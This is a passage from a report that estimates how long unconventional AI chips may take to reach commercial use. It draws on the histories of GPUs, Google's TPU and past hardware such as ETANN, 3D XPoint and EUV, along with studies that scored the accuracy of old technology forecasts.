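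Google therefore bought GPUs for training and started designing its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for inference. It aimed for 10 times the GPU's performance per dollar. Engineers designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, less time than the rules of thumb given earlier would predict. They saved time by leaving out support for skipping zeros, letting the host server send the instructions, and putting the chip on a card that fitted existing servers. The TPU entered service in 2015.

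The TPU performs 65,536 multiplications at once, like the 256 × 256 crossbar described earlier, but with digital circuits. Jouppi and colleagues found that it ran Google's own networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel CPU, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. The comparison left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the memory protection that Google required in its servers. The K80 also did badly because Google's users were waiting for answers, which ruled out the large batches that GPUs need to run efficiently. Memory bandwidth limited the TPU's speed on four of the six networks.

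### How long each step took

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung's paper, January 2004 | GPUs common in the ImageNet contest, about 2013 | 9 years |
| Oh and Jung's paper | TPU in Google's data centers, 2015 | 11 years |
| Public beta of CUDA, February 2007 | GPUs common in the contest | 6 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | GPUs common in the contest | 1 year |
| AlexNet | TPU in Google's data centers | 3 years |

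Two of these end points are imprecise. "Common in the contest" is a proxy for general use in research, but image recognition adopted GPUs before some other fields. Google used the TPU in its data centers but did not sell it, so the chip would not have counted as a paid shipment under the definitions used for unconventional hardware. Tesla products for data centers, however, were on sale within about four years of Oh and Jung's paper, but to customers who wanted them for other kinds of computing.

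The nine- and eleven-year lags are poor estimates for an analog or photonic chip. GPUs were already in mass production in 2004, so the lags measure only how long an existing product took to spread to a new use. An analog chip also has to get through design, yield problems and the ramp-up to mass production. The date to count from is hard to choose too. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how hardware shapes AI research, lists a promising but short-lived analog neural-network chip from 1991. Adding eleven years to that date would have wrongly predicted analog AI in data centers in 2002.

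The one-year lag after AlexNet is more informative because it measures how fast researchers switch once the evidence is clear and the hardware is on sale. If an analog chip had a comparable success before it was in volume production, the one to three years from tape-out to volume production would add to that lag.

### Fair forecasts in 2006, 2009 and 2012

The percentages below are judgments of what the public evidence supported at the time. They inevitably benefit from hindsight, and both events happened.

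| Event | Forecast at end of 2006 | End of 2009 | End of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs train most leading image-recognition systems by the end of 2014 | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| A large company runs neural networks on a purpose-built chip in its data centers by the end of 2015 | 2% | 5% | 25% |

At the end of 2006, an outsider could have read Oh and Jung's paper, the much more modest results of Steinkraus and colleagues, and *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, which turned convolutions into matrix products that a GPU could handle. CUDA was a month old, but the bigger doubt was about neural networks themselves, since digit recognition was moving toward rival methods such as support vector machines. Steinkraus and colleagues also warned that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster", because the machines were expensive,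 poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three researchers had experienced this with analog chips. The outsider could safely have put the chance of GPUs finding paying customers in scientific and industrial computing by 2010 at 85% or more, because Nvidia had the product, the compiler and interested companies.

Three years later, a forecaster who read Raina and colleagues would have known that a gaming card could be up to 73 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU on large networks. But there was still no reason to want large networks, and Krizhevsky's 58% result did not provide one. Other methods won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011.

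AlexNet gave researchers a reason to use GPUs, and forecasts of GPU use in research should have risen immediately. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, from 2013, still treated large clusters of ordinary computers as a competing way to train bigger models. In 2012, Google had used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, but a year later a few servers with GPUs could do comparable work.

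A purpose-built chip was much less certain. Hooker cites a typical development time of two to three years, so a project that began in early 2013 would have finished between early 2015 and early 2016. No outsider knew of such a project, and Google had not decided to start one.

The 5% forecast from 2006 has a Brier score of (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90, which is very poor, but 5% may still have been the right probability. If twenty ideas had equally weak support, a forecaster who gave each a 5% chance should expect one of them to succeed.

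One large gain in accuracy on a task that people cared about moved the estimate more than 100-fold speed-ups did. The equivalent for unconventional hardware would be a photonic or thermodynamic machine that ran a better model than customers could afford to run on GPUs, which would count for much more than another simulated energy saving.

### Four conditions that helped GPUs

The GPU's first advantage was that gamers had already paid for its development. Hooker puts the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million. That is $30 to $80 per chip when spread over a million gaming cards, but $3,000 to $8,000 per chip over 10,000, this report's threshold for volume deployment, before manufacturing costs. Gamers also paid for the improvements, and Steinkraus and colleagues noted that each new generation ran code written for the previous one.

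No maker of unconventional AI chips has a market like that. Mythic comes closest in one respect, because other industries pay for the flash memory technology it uses, but they don't pay for its chips. Photonic computing may eventually benefit from factories that make optical links. BrainChip's sales to makers of wearable devices could grow into a consumer market, but its chip is digital.

CUDA was the second condition. It was useful for oil exploration, finance and physics, so it didn't depend on neural networks succeeding. Most analog and photonic chips perform one kind of operation, so programmers could do little with a general language for them. A more realistic equivalent is a compiler that takes a model written in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, and runs it on the new chip without the customer noticing the change in hardware. Aifer and colleagues leave that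 to the last phase of their roadmap. Compiling for these chips is also harder than compiling for a GPU if the model needs fine-tuning for each chip.

Cheap access mattered because the people who tried neural networks on GPUs were mostly academics who didn't need anyone's permission. Raina and colleagues were at Stanford, and Dan Cireşan began part of his work as a PhD student in Romania. They could buy the same cards as gamers. Extropic's planned Z1 sticks would be the closest equivalent if their price is low, and outside researchers can already connect remotely to the company's existing cluster. EnCharge's EN100 is a small laptop card, which is the right form, but it still has no public price.

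The fourth condition, a workload that suddenly grows in value, looks like the easiest for unconventional hardware to meet. Demand for AI computing has grown enormously, and data centers no longer have the spare machines that made Google's early programs almost free to run. But in 2012 the growth went to GPUs because CPUs, the established hardware, were tens of times slower at the work. GPUs are now the established hardware, and they do the work well and are still improving quickly. New demand therefore helps unconventional hardware mainly where GPUs fall short, such as at sites that can't get more electricity or in devices with tiny batteries.

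Unconventional hardware therefore meets only one of the four conditions, and its strongest competitor meets that one too. GPUs are a single case, which is not enough to tell whether all four conditions were necessary. The TPU did not need the first and third because Google was both its maker and its customer, and already had the software and servers.

### The hardware lottery and the reply to it

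Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Many of the specialized machines of that period were built for programming languages designed for logic, and the neural-network chips of the 1990s had no consumer market to sustain their development. Deep networks took off only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for games.

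She thinks specialization makes the problem worse. Chip designers want a use that will last more than three years, so they optimize for models that already have customers, and ideas that need different hardware become more expensive to try. This may have held back the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes the same point about diffusion models for text, but adds that the lottery speeds up research by concentrating effort on what works now.

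If Hooker is right, comparisons between GPUs and unconventional chips favor GPUs, because the models used in the tests were developed on GPUs. A thermodynamic chip might do much better on models that nobody has developed yet. That is a reason not to rule out such chips permanently, but it makes their commercial use in the next few years less likely, since somebody would have to develop the models first. Hooker names analog, optical and neuromorphic computing among the fields where funding will be the bottleneck, and cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials.

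Her argument is hard to test because, as she concedes, nobody can easily work out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. ImageNet's million labeled photographs also helped deep networks win, and a faster chip in 1995 would not have provided that data.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, argues that researchers don't have to wait for suitable hardware to appear by chance. It recommends writing algorithms for new platforms before they are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them, or designing the two together. The TPU partly supports this view, but Google designed it around networks it was already running. Hardware for sparse networks, one of the essay's examples, is less encouraging, since customers never used the weight-skipping feature of Nvidia's Ampere chips.

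Extropic is now trying this kind of joint design with its Z1T network, and Unconventional AI with its Un-0 image generator. Their task is harder than Krizhevsky's was in 2009, because he could time his code on a GPU the day he wrote it, whereas Un-0 runs on a simulation of a chip that doesn't exist. Google's experience suggests that joint design works best when one organization controls the model, the software and the data center. If such an organization committed one of its production models to an unconventional chip, that should considerably raise a forecaster's estimate of the chip's chance of commercial use.

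## Base rates from other new kinds of computing hardware

The GPU's move into AI is a single case, and GPUs were already in mass production when it began, whereas most new kinds of computing hardware start as one device in a laboratory. A forecaster can collect cases that started this way into a reference class, a set of comparable past technologies, and work out how fast they reached the market and what share did (the base rate). Of the eight technologies below, two had a product on sale within 20 years of the first laboratory result, and neither product lasted.

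| Technology | First laboratory result | Promised date | First product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryotron, a superconducting switch | 1961 | – | None | IBM stopped work in 1965 |
| IBM's Josephson computer | 1966 | Prototype in "a few years" (said in 1982) | None | Canceled in 1983 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 1985 | 2009 (said in 2005) | 2019 | Used for advanced chips |
| Silicon photonics for data links | 1985 | – | 2007 | Millions of units sold |
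| ETANN, Intel's analog neural chip | About 1988 | – | 1989 | No lasting use |
| FinFET transistor | 1989 | About 2010 (said in 2000) | 2012 | Standard in processors |
| 3D XPoint memory | By about 2005 | 2015 | 2017 | Withdrawn in 2021–22 |
| HP's memristor memory | 2006 | 2013 (said in 2011) | None | Dropped from HP's planned computer in 2015 |

Some of these dates are judgment calls. IEEE (2020) says Intel's first FinFET chips came off the production line in 2011, while the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* dates the first commercial processors to 2012. The cryotron was invented before 1961, the year by which General Electric had a working memory circuit made of cryotrons. The 2005 date for 3D XPoint is inferred from its makers' statement in 2015 that they had spent more than a decade on research.

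Two other cases, wafer-scale chips and optical computing, have no clear starting date, so the first calculation below leaves them out. Trilogy Systems, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl founded in 1980, tried to make chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and gave up in 1984. Cerebras released a wafer-scale AI chip in 2019. Optical computing attracted much research in the 1980s, and Bell Labs showed an experimental optical processor in January 1990, but no commercial computer came of it.

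### ETANN, an analog chip without a workload

According to the Computer History Museum, Intel became interested in the idea behind its Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network (ETANN) chip in the winter of 1987–88, after two of its staff met Carver Mead on a recruiting trip to Caltech. One of them, Bruce McCormick, returned wanting to build neural networks from Intel's flash memory cells. Intel announced the chip at a neural-network conference in 1989. It had 64 analog neurons and 10,240 analog synapses (weights), and Intel sold it with a training system that connected to a PC.

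Intel brought ETANN to market almost at once because the chip used a kind of memory cell that Intel already made. But hardly anyone had a use for it, though at least one military project tried to build a missile seeker around it. The columnist John C. Dvorak wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Neural networks were then too small to do much, and ETANN held too few weights to change that. The network that set a record for reading handwritten digits in 2010 had up to 12 million weights, enough to fill nearly 1,200 ETANN chips.

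Intel's next neural chip after the analog ETANN, the Ni1000, was entirely digital, Tech Monitor reported at the time. EnCharge and Mythic have a much better market than ETANN did, because their customers already run neural networks all day. Still, the Ni1000 suggests that customers who want neural-network hardware don't necessarily want it to be analog.

### 3D XPoint, a memory that shipped and was withdrawn

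On July 28, 2015, Intel and Micron (2015) announced a new type of memory that was "now in production". Its cells sit where two sets of wires cross, as in an analog crossbar, but each cell stores a single bit. The companies compared its speed and density with different kinds of memory. They described it as up to 1,000 times faster than NAND flash, the cheap, slow memory in solid-state drives, and 10 times denser than "conventional memory", which, according to a footnote in the press release, meant DRAM, the fast, expensive memory next to a processor.

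Intel sold the memory under the name Optane, and it reached the market two years late. By then, according to Gwennap's *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, it was too expensive for most storage and too slow for server memory. Customers compared it with the stronger rival in each market. Memory modules were the larger opportunity, but only Intel's processors and some of its programmable chips could use them. Micron executive Sumit Sadana said in *3D XPoint Update Call* (2021) that data-center applications would need complex changes to benefit fully, and that these would take the whole industry years.

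Low sales then kept the cost high. Micron's 3D XPoint factory in Utah was so underused that it cost the company more than $400 million a year. A storage analyst quoted in EE Journal's *Optane, We Hardly Knew Yeh* believed Intel was subsidizing Optane to sell it at about half the price of DRAM. Micron quit 3D XPoint in March 2021 and sold the factory, the only one making the memory in volume. Intel gave up on Optane in 2022 and took a $559 million charge, on top of an estimated $7 billion in earlier losses.

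3D XPoint would have passed this report's volume deployment threshold of 10,000 chips a year, since Micron had it in mass production. But a data center that had rewritten its software for Optane would still have lost its supplier about five years after launch. Customers would take a similar risk with analog chips that need retrained models.

### EUV lithography, a success after 34 years

Chip factories print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. In 1985, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT made the first pattern with what is now called extreme-ultraviolet light. When he reported it the next year, his audience treated it as "a big fish story", he recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Kinoshita, 2005).

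EUV lithography uses mirrors instead of lenses, and each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so four mirrors pass on at most about 24% of it (0.7⁴) and six pass on about 12%. The mirrors also have to be very smooth. The best surface of the right shape was accurate to about 8 nanometers in 1990, and engineers did not reach 0.3 until 2000. The remaining problem was the brightness of the light source. When Kinoshita wrote in 2005, the industry's roadmap expected EUV in factories in 2009, but light sources produced about 10 watts and a factory needed 115.

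In April 2014, five years after the promised date, Nanowerk (2014) reported that EUV light sources were still producing only 10 to 15 watts, although one supplier claimed 43. By 2019, according to Naulleau (2019), in *EUV Lithography*, commercial machines had 250-watt sources and could process 145 wafers an hour, and volume production began that year. A forecaster without inside knowledge could have tracked source power and seen that the 2009 date was unrealistic, but could not have predicted from it how quickly the problem would be solved after 2014.

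EUV survived the ten-year delay because chipmakers thought they had no good alternative. The American government paid for research from 1993, and Intel and other companies joined a few years later. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the machines' manufacturer, ASML, puts the total development cost in the billions. Buyers of AI chips can order more GPUs instead, so they have less reason to support a photonic or thermodynamic chip through a delay that long.

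### Why the others succeeded or failed

IBM's Josephson computer failed mainly because silicon improved. A Josephson junction is a superconducting switch, and in 1966 IBM's Juri Matisoo demonstrated one that switched in less than a billionth of a second. According to Mody (2016), the project grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year, with the US National Security Agency paying about a quarter. In 1980 an internal study estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force then voted to cancel the project.

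One of the other three, Joseph Logue, persuaded IBM to let him run the project for two more years. A second study found that the junctions' tendency to miss a reset could only be cured by slowing them down, and that silicon had got further ahead than expected. IBM canceled the project on September 23, 1983. A Japanese program that ran until 1989 came to the same conclusion. Silicon had already beaten the cryotron in the early 1960s, so this was the second superconducting computer to lose that race. (Today's superconducting quantum computers also contain Josephson junctions, but they are a different kind of machine.)

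HP's memristor, a resistor that remembers its last setting, failed because nobody had worked out how to make large numbers of them reliable enough to sell, according to a later article in Scientific American. In 2011, HP and the memory maker Hynix planned a launch for the summer of 2013, according to eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*. The date then moved to 2014. By June 2014, HP planned to have sample chips in 2015 and memory modules after that (AIwire, 2014), with the modules due in 2016 according to Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon*. After nearly three years, the expected launch was no closer. A year later, HP designed its new computer around other memory (Engadget, 2015).

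FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the chip as a thin fin, are the case where the forecast was accurate. In 2000, researchers at Berkeley estimated that high-volume production was about ten years away (Rhodes 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*), and Intel took 11 or 12. Flat transistors still worked well in 2000, and the Berkeley team's leader, Chenming Hu, later explained the wait to IEEE by saying "It was not broken yet". He was predicting when the old design would fail, which was fairly easy because transistors were shrinking steadily.

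Silicon photonics also became a commercial product only once there was a need for it. Richard Soref published his first paper on it in 1985 (SPIE, *Richard A. Soref*). In 2007 the American company Luxtera brought out an optical cable that it called the first product of its kind (Laser Focus World, 2007, *Luxtera unveils first CMOS photonics product, a 40G optical active cable*), and in 2016 Intel began shipping faster links to data centers (Feldman, 2016, *Intel Paves the Way for Silicon Photonics with First Shipping Products*). Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics*, note that the commercially successful chips held 10 to 500 optical components, and they place photonic computing in the next generation, with 500 to 10,000. The success of optical links is therefore only partial evidence that optical processors will succeed.

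### Counting the unfinished cases

Five of the eight technologies reached the market, after 1, 12, 22, 23 and 34 years, so their median lag is 22 years. This median excludes the other three, whose lags are unknown. HP's memristor, for example, has gone 20 years without a product, so if one ever appears, the lag will be more than 20 years. Statisticians call such cases censored.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, makes use of censored cases for as long as anyone has observed them. Each time a technology gets a product, the forecaster counts the technologies that had none just before and whose history is known up to that point. If that number is n and the number getting a product is d, the share still without a product shrinks by a factor of 1 − d/n. After *t* years the share is

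S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each lag up to *t*. For these eight cases, observed to the end of 2026, the steps are as follows.

| Years since first result | Technology | Still without a product just before | Share without a product afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ETANN reaches the market | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 12 | 3D XPoint reaches the market | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
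| 20 | Memristor's record ends | 6 | 75% |
| 22 | Silicon photonics reaches the market | 5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 23 | FinFET reaches the market | 4 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| 34 | EUV reaches the market | 3 | 45% × 2/3 = 30% |

The share without a product falls below half at 23 years, the median. It then stays at 30% because the Josephson computer and the cryotron still have no product after 60 and 65 years. The chance of a product is 13% within 10 years and 25% within 20. These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only eight cases. Even if the eight were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

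By the same curve, a technology that has gone 10 years without a product has a 14% chance (1 − 0.75/0.875) of getting one in the next 10. After 20 years without one, the chance of a product in the next five years is 40% (1 − 0.45/0.75), but that estimate is based entirely on silicon photonics and FinFETs.

The calculation above keeps canceled projects in the count until 2026, since anyone could have revived them and nobody has brought one to market. Ending the Josephson computer's record in 1983, when IBM stopped, would assume that it had the same prospects as the projects that remained, but companies cancel projects because their prospects are worse. Ending all three failures' records at cancellation gives a curve that reaches zero at 34 years, implying that every technology eventually succeeds.

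### How the choice of class changes the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with other classes and definitions.

| Class or definition | Cases | Product within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median lag (years) | Still without one after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight technologies | 8 | 13% | 25% | 23 | 30% |
| Adding wafer-scale chips and 1980s optical computing | 10 | 10% | 20% | 34 | 30% |
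| New devices in standard factories | 3 | 33% | 33% | 22 | 0% |
| New materials or processes | 5 | 0% | 20% | Not reached | 53% |
| The eight, counting only lasting commercial use | 8 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 50% |
| The eight, dropping canceled projects at cancellation | 8 | 13% | 30% | 22 | 0% |

The second row counts wafer-scale chips from Trilogy's founding in 1980 and optical computing from Bell Labs' processor of 1990. The two extra cases move the median by 11 years but change the 10-year and 20-year shares much less, so a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on any one median.

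The division by factory matters more for whether a technology reaches the market than for when. ETANN, FinFETs and silicon photonics are all made mostly of silicon with methods that chip factories already had or could extend, and all three reached the market. Of the five technologies that needed new materials or a new process, only 3D XPoint and EUV reached it. EnCharge's capacitor design belongs in the first group, and phase-change arrays like IBM's belong in the second. The grouping is partly a matter of judgment, though, because engineers had to invent new ways to carve very thin fins before they could mass-produce FinFETs. Moving FinFETs to the second group would give that group a median of 34 years.

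The standard-factory group's 33% within 10 years is due entirely to ETANN, which found no lasting use. In the fifth row, a technology counts as successful only once it was established in the market. For silicon photonics that was 2016, when Intel began volume shipments, while ETANN and 3D XPoint count as never having succeeded. By this measure, none of the eight technologies succeeded within 20 years. A forecaster should start from the first row to estimate when a first paid shipment will happen, and from the fifth to estimate when the hardware will reach 1% of the AI market.

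One argument for expecting shorter lags today is that several of these technologies went unused for years until a need for them arose. AI companies already want cheaper and more efficient arithmetic, so an analog chip that worked well wouldn't face the delay that FinFETs did. This argument applies less to the Josephson computer and 3D XPoint, which were aimed at needs that customers already had and that existing hardware met well enough.

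### Commercialization times in energy

Technologies outside computing have long lags too. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers 13 technologies, including solar panels, nuclear power, mobile phones and LCD televisions. The median time from laboratory prototype to first commercial product was 18 years, with a range of 5 to 37. The median time from first product to widespread use, defined as 20% of the technology's peak numbers, was also 18 years. The median for the whole process was 32 years.

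| | Cases | On the market within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and consumer technologies | 13 | 31% | 62% | 18 |
| Computing hardware, successes only | 5 | 20% | 40% | 22 |
| Computing hardware, all eight | 8 | 13% | 25% | 23 |

Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. In that comparison, computing hardware was slightly slower, though five cases are too few to establish a difference. Including the computing failures lowers the 20-year share from 40% to 25%, and including failed energy technologies would presumably lower the energy figures too.

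Among the subgroups, products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years to reach widespread use, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. Electricity generation took 43, probably in part because power stations last for decades. Replacement products are the closest match for AI accelerators, which do a job that customers already pay for and wear out or become obsolete in three to five years. DRAM spread much faster than that. According to EE Journal, magnetic-core memory, the standard for two decades, died out within about five years of DRAM's arrival in 1970. But DRAM did the same job for existing programs. A chip that needs its own compiler or retrained models would probably spread more slowly.

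### The bias in remembered cases

All eight technologies are famous enough for someone to have written their history. Successful technologies get histories because they are widely used, and failures get them when they were expensive or came from a company like IBM or Intel. Small laboratory projects that ended quietly are missing, so the class probably contains too many successes. The share that became products, five in eight, is too high for laboratory devices in general.

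Forgetting past hardware can bias the rate in the other direction, however, when the question is whether *any* product appears. SIGARCH, the computer-architecture society, has published a list of commercial neural-network chips and machines from the 1980s and 1990s, from companies including Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and IBM. Most of these products are now obscure. If a forecaster added ten of them to the class, all demonstrated around 1990 and on sale within a few years, the share with a product within 10 years would rise from 13% to 61% (11 of 18), and the share in lasting use after 34 years would fall from 50% to 19%. Both changes fit an industry where startups announce far more chips than they sell in volume.

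A better reference class would track every item on a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the devices in an old industry roadmap or all the papers from one conference session. EE Journal's list of candidates for a memory as cheap as storage and nearly as fast as DRAM comes closer, because it groups technologies by their intended use. It includes improved flash, ferroelectric memory, resistive memory, memristors and phase-change memory. By 2022, after decades of work on some of them, none could match DRAM on capacity or cost per bit.

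## How accurate technology forecasts are and what outsiders cannot see

Readers can check a forecast against the track record of past forecasters as well as the history of past hardware. Much of what outsiders read about analog and photonic chips is predictions by experts, analysts and the companies themselves. Researchers who scored old technology forecasts have reported success rates from 12% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from how they defined success.

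### How researchers scored old forecasts

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate how each had turned out, from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 averaged 2 or better.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes it to mean that they expected nearly all the innovations to happen. If they were 90% sure of each one and 45% happened, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Someone who gave every item a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better because lower scores mean more accurate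 forecasts.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) assessed about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in December 2026 for December 2031 would succeed if the event came between mid-2030 and mid-2033. About 38% of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

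*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to 435 forecasts made at least 10 years ahead, taken from reports on population, the economy, energy and technology. The success rate was 35% overall and 37% for technology.

The most encouraging result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), in which 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare around 2020 scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. Some of the predictions came from a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them and could give partial credit. They counted a prediction as entirely true if the system had reached technology readiness level 8, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

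Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used worldwide sales, mostly for 2015, to score the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to score, and four of the other 33 had sales above $10 billion.

| Forecasts | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations for 2000, listed in 1967 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
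| About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| 435 long-term forecasts on many subjects | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| 81 military technologies for 2020 | Qualified, on sale or in use | 76%, with partial credit |
| 33 "breakthroughs" from 2001–2005 | More than $10 billion in sales by 2015 | 12% |

Analog neural chips met Kott and Perconti's test in 1989, when Intel put ETANN on sale, and photonic processors have now met it too. That test is much weaker than volume deployment, while $10 billion in sales is a much stronger one. A company that sold 10,000 accelerators a year at $10,000 each would earn $100 million. Nineteen of Funk's 33 technologies, or 58%, had reached $100 million in sales 10 to 14 years after the magazine chose them. This figure is generous, because it covers whole technologies instead of single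 companies, and Funk leaned toward the larger market when a definition was unclear. The two choices closest to AI hardware were silicon photonics, with sales between $100 million and $1 billion, and "universal memory", with less than $100 million.

Of the five dated promises from chip companies that have come due, only BrainChip's would count as a success by Fye and colleagues' rule. That 20% success rate is below the 38%.

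### Horizon, method and subject

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A larger study from 2012 also found that short-term forecasts did best. The 2012 researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

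Mullins's later study gives no reason to trust a forecast for 2036 as much as one for 2029, even though its forecasts 10 years ahead succeeded 34% of the time and those more than 20 years ahead 36%. A forecast counted as a success if it missed by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a 10-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. The study also had no forecasts shorter than 10 years.

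The evidence on forecasting methods has similar problems. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and half of the trend forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural populations, which change slowly, so the comparison is partly between subjects rather than methods. Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. But the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show this for the experts, at 16%, is no evidence that they were better.

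Open Philanthropy, which sponsored that study, was also skeptical. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, it calls the random-guess comparison unconvincing and concludes that little can be learned from old forecasts, because few came with probabilities and many were too vague to check.

Fye and colleagues suggest that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and numerical methods at predicting *when*. In their sample, expert forecasts had the most events that eventually took place. In Mullins's data, however, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts ever came true, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts. Most of those expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the question is still open.

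Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too early as one that was too late. According to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, the 2012 study even found that late dates were more common. This seems to conflict with the delays in chip companies' dates, but researchers can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's sample, the event had happened for 236 of 423 forecasts. The rest include all the forecasts of technologies that, like IBM's Josephson computer, never arrived, and those forecasts were far too optimistic.

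Accuracy differed more clearly by subject. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends in the capability and cost of computers that were already under way in 1967. Digital AI chips have such a trend today, but analog, photonic and thermodynamic chips don't, because hardly any have reached a second commercial generation. Outsiders can therefore predict the GPUs of 2030 with more confidence than they can predict these alternatives.

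How much expertise helps is also unclear. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were coming true, and that specific expertise made no difference. Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found 3 to 10% accuracy for those with enough clear predictions to score. Steve Yegge, an engineer with deep knowledge of his industry, scored 50%, though Luu picked him from memory as someone with a good record. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, but Luu graded a list of them and got 7%. A forecaster's own account of past successes is therefore weak evidence unless someone else has checked it.

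All these success rates also leave out technologies the forecasters didn't predict. Funk lists eight that *Technology Review* missed and that had more than $10 billion in sales by 2015, including smartphones and cloud computing. In medicine, a 2001 expert panel made 17 predictions with a 20-year horizon. Fifteen were close or at least in the right direction, but the panel missed three breakthroughs (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*). The first unconventional chip to sell in volume could likewise come from a company that no forecast mentions.

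Trained forecasters have a better record, but mostly on short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to forecast world events, and most of its questions ran for one to six months, according to Open Philanthropy. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* extrapolates from the project's results and finds them compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, but that is weak support for a forecast about chips in 2030. The neuromorphic question described earlier is one of the few scored questions on computing hardware. The crowd gave Intel a 19% chance, and the answer was yes.

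AI systems' forecasting is harder to test because a model asked to "predict" the hardware of 2019 may have been trained on text that describes it. Only questions that are still open give a fair test, so testing a five-year forecast takes five years.

### The hype cycle as a forecast

News coverage of new hardware often uses the "hype cycle", a curve that the research company Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as useful products appear. Gartner (2026) published its latest hype cycle for AI in October. Gartner says an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, although some drop out.

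The evidence for this pattern is poor. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence. Some spread without a collapse, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came back. Three to five years is also much shorter than the median of 18 years that the 13 energy and consumer technologies took from first product to widespread use.

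The curve also can't be scored like a dated forecast, because its vertical axis is expectations, which have no agreed unit. Two analysts could put photonic computing on opposite sides of the peak. Expectations may also recover for social reasons even if the technology hasn't improved. At most, a forecaster could use The Economist's estimate as a rough base rate. If a technology really is in the trough, it has about a 40% chance of recovering, but the estimate doesn't include a date.

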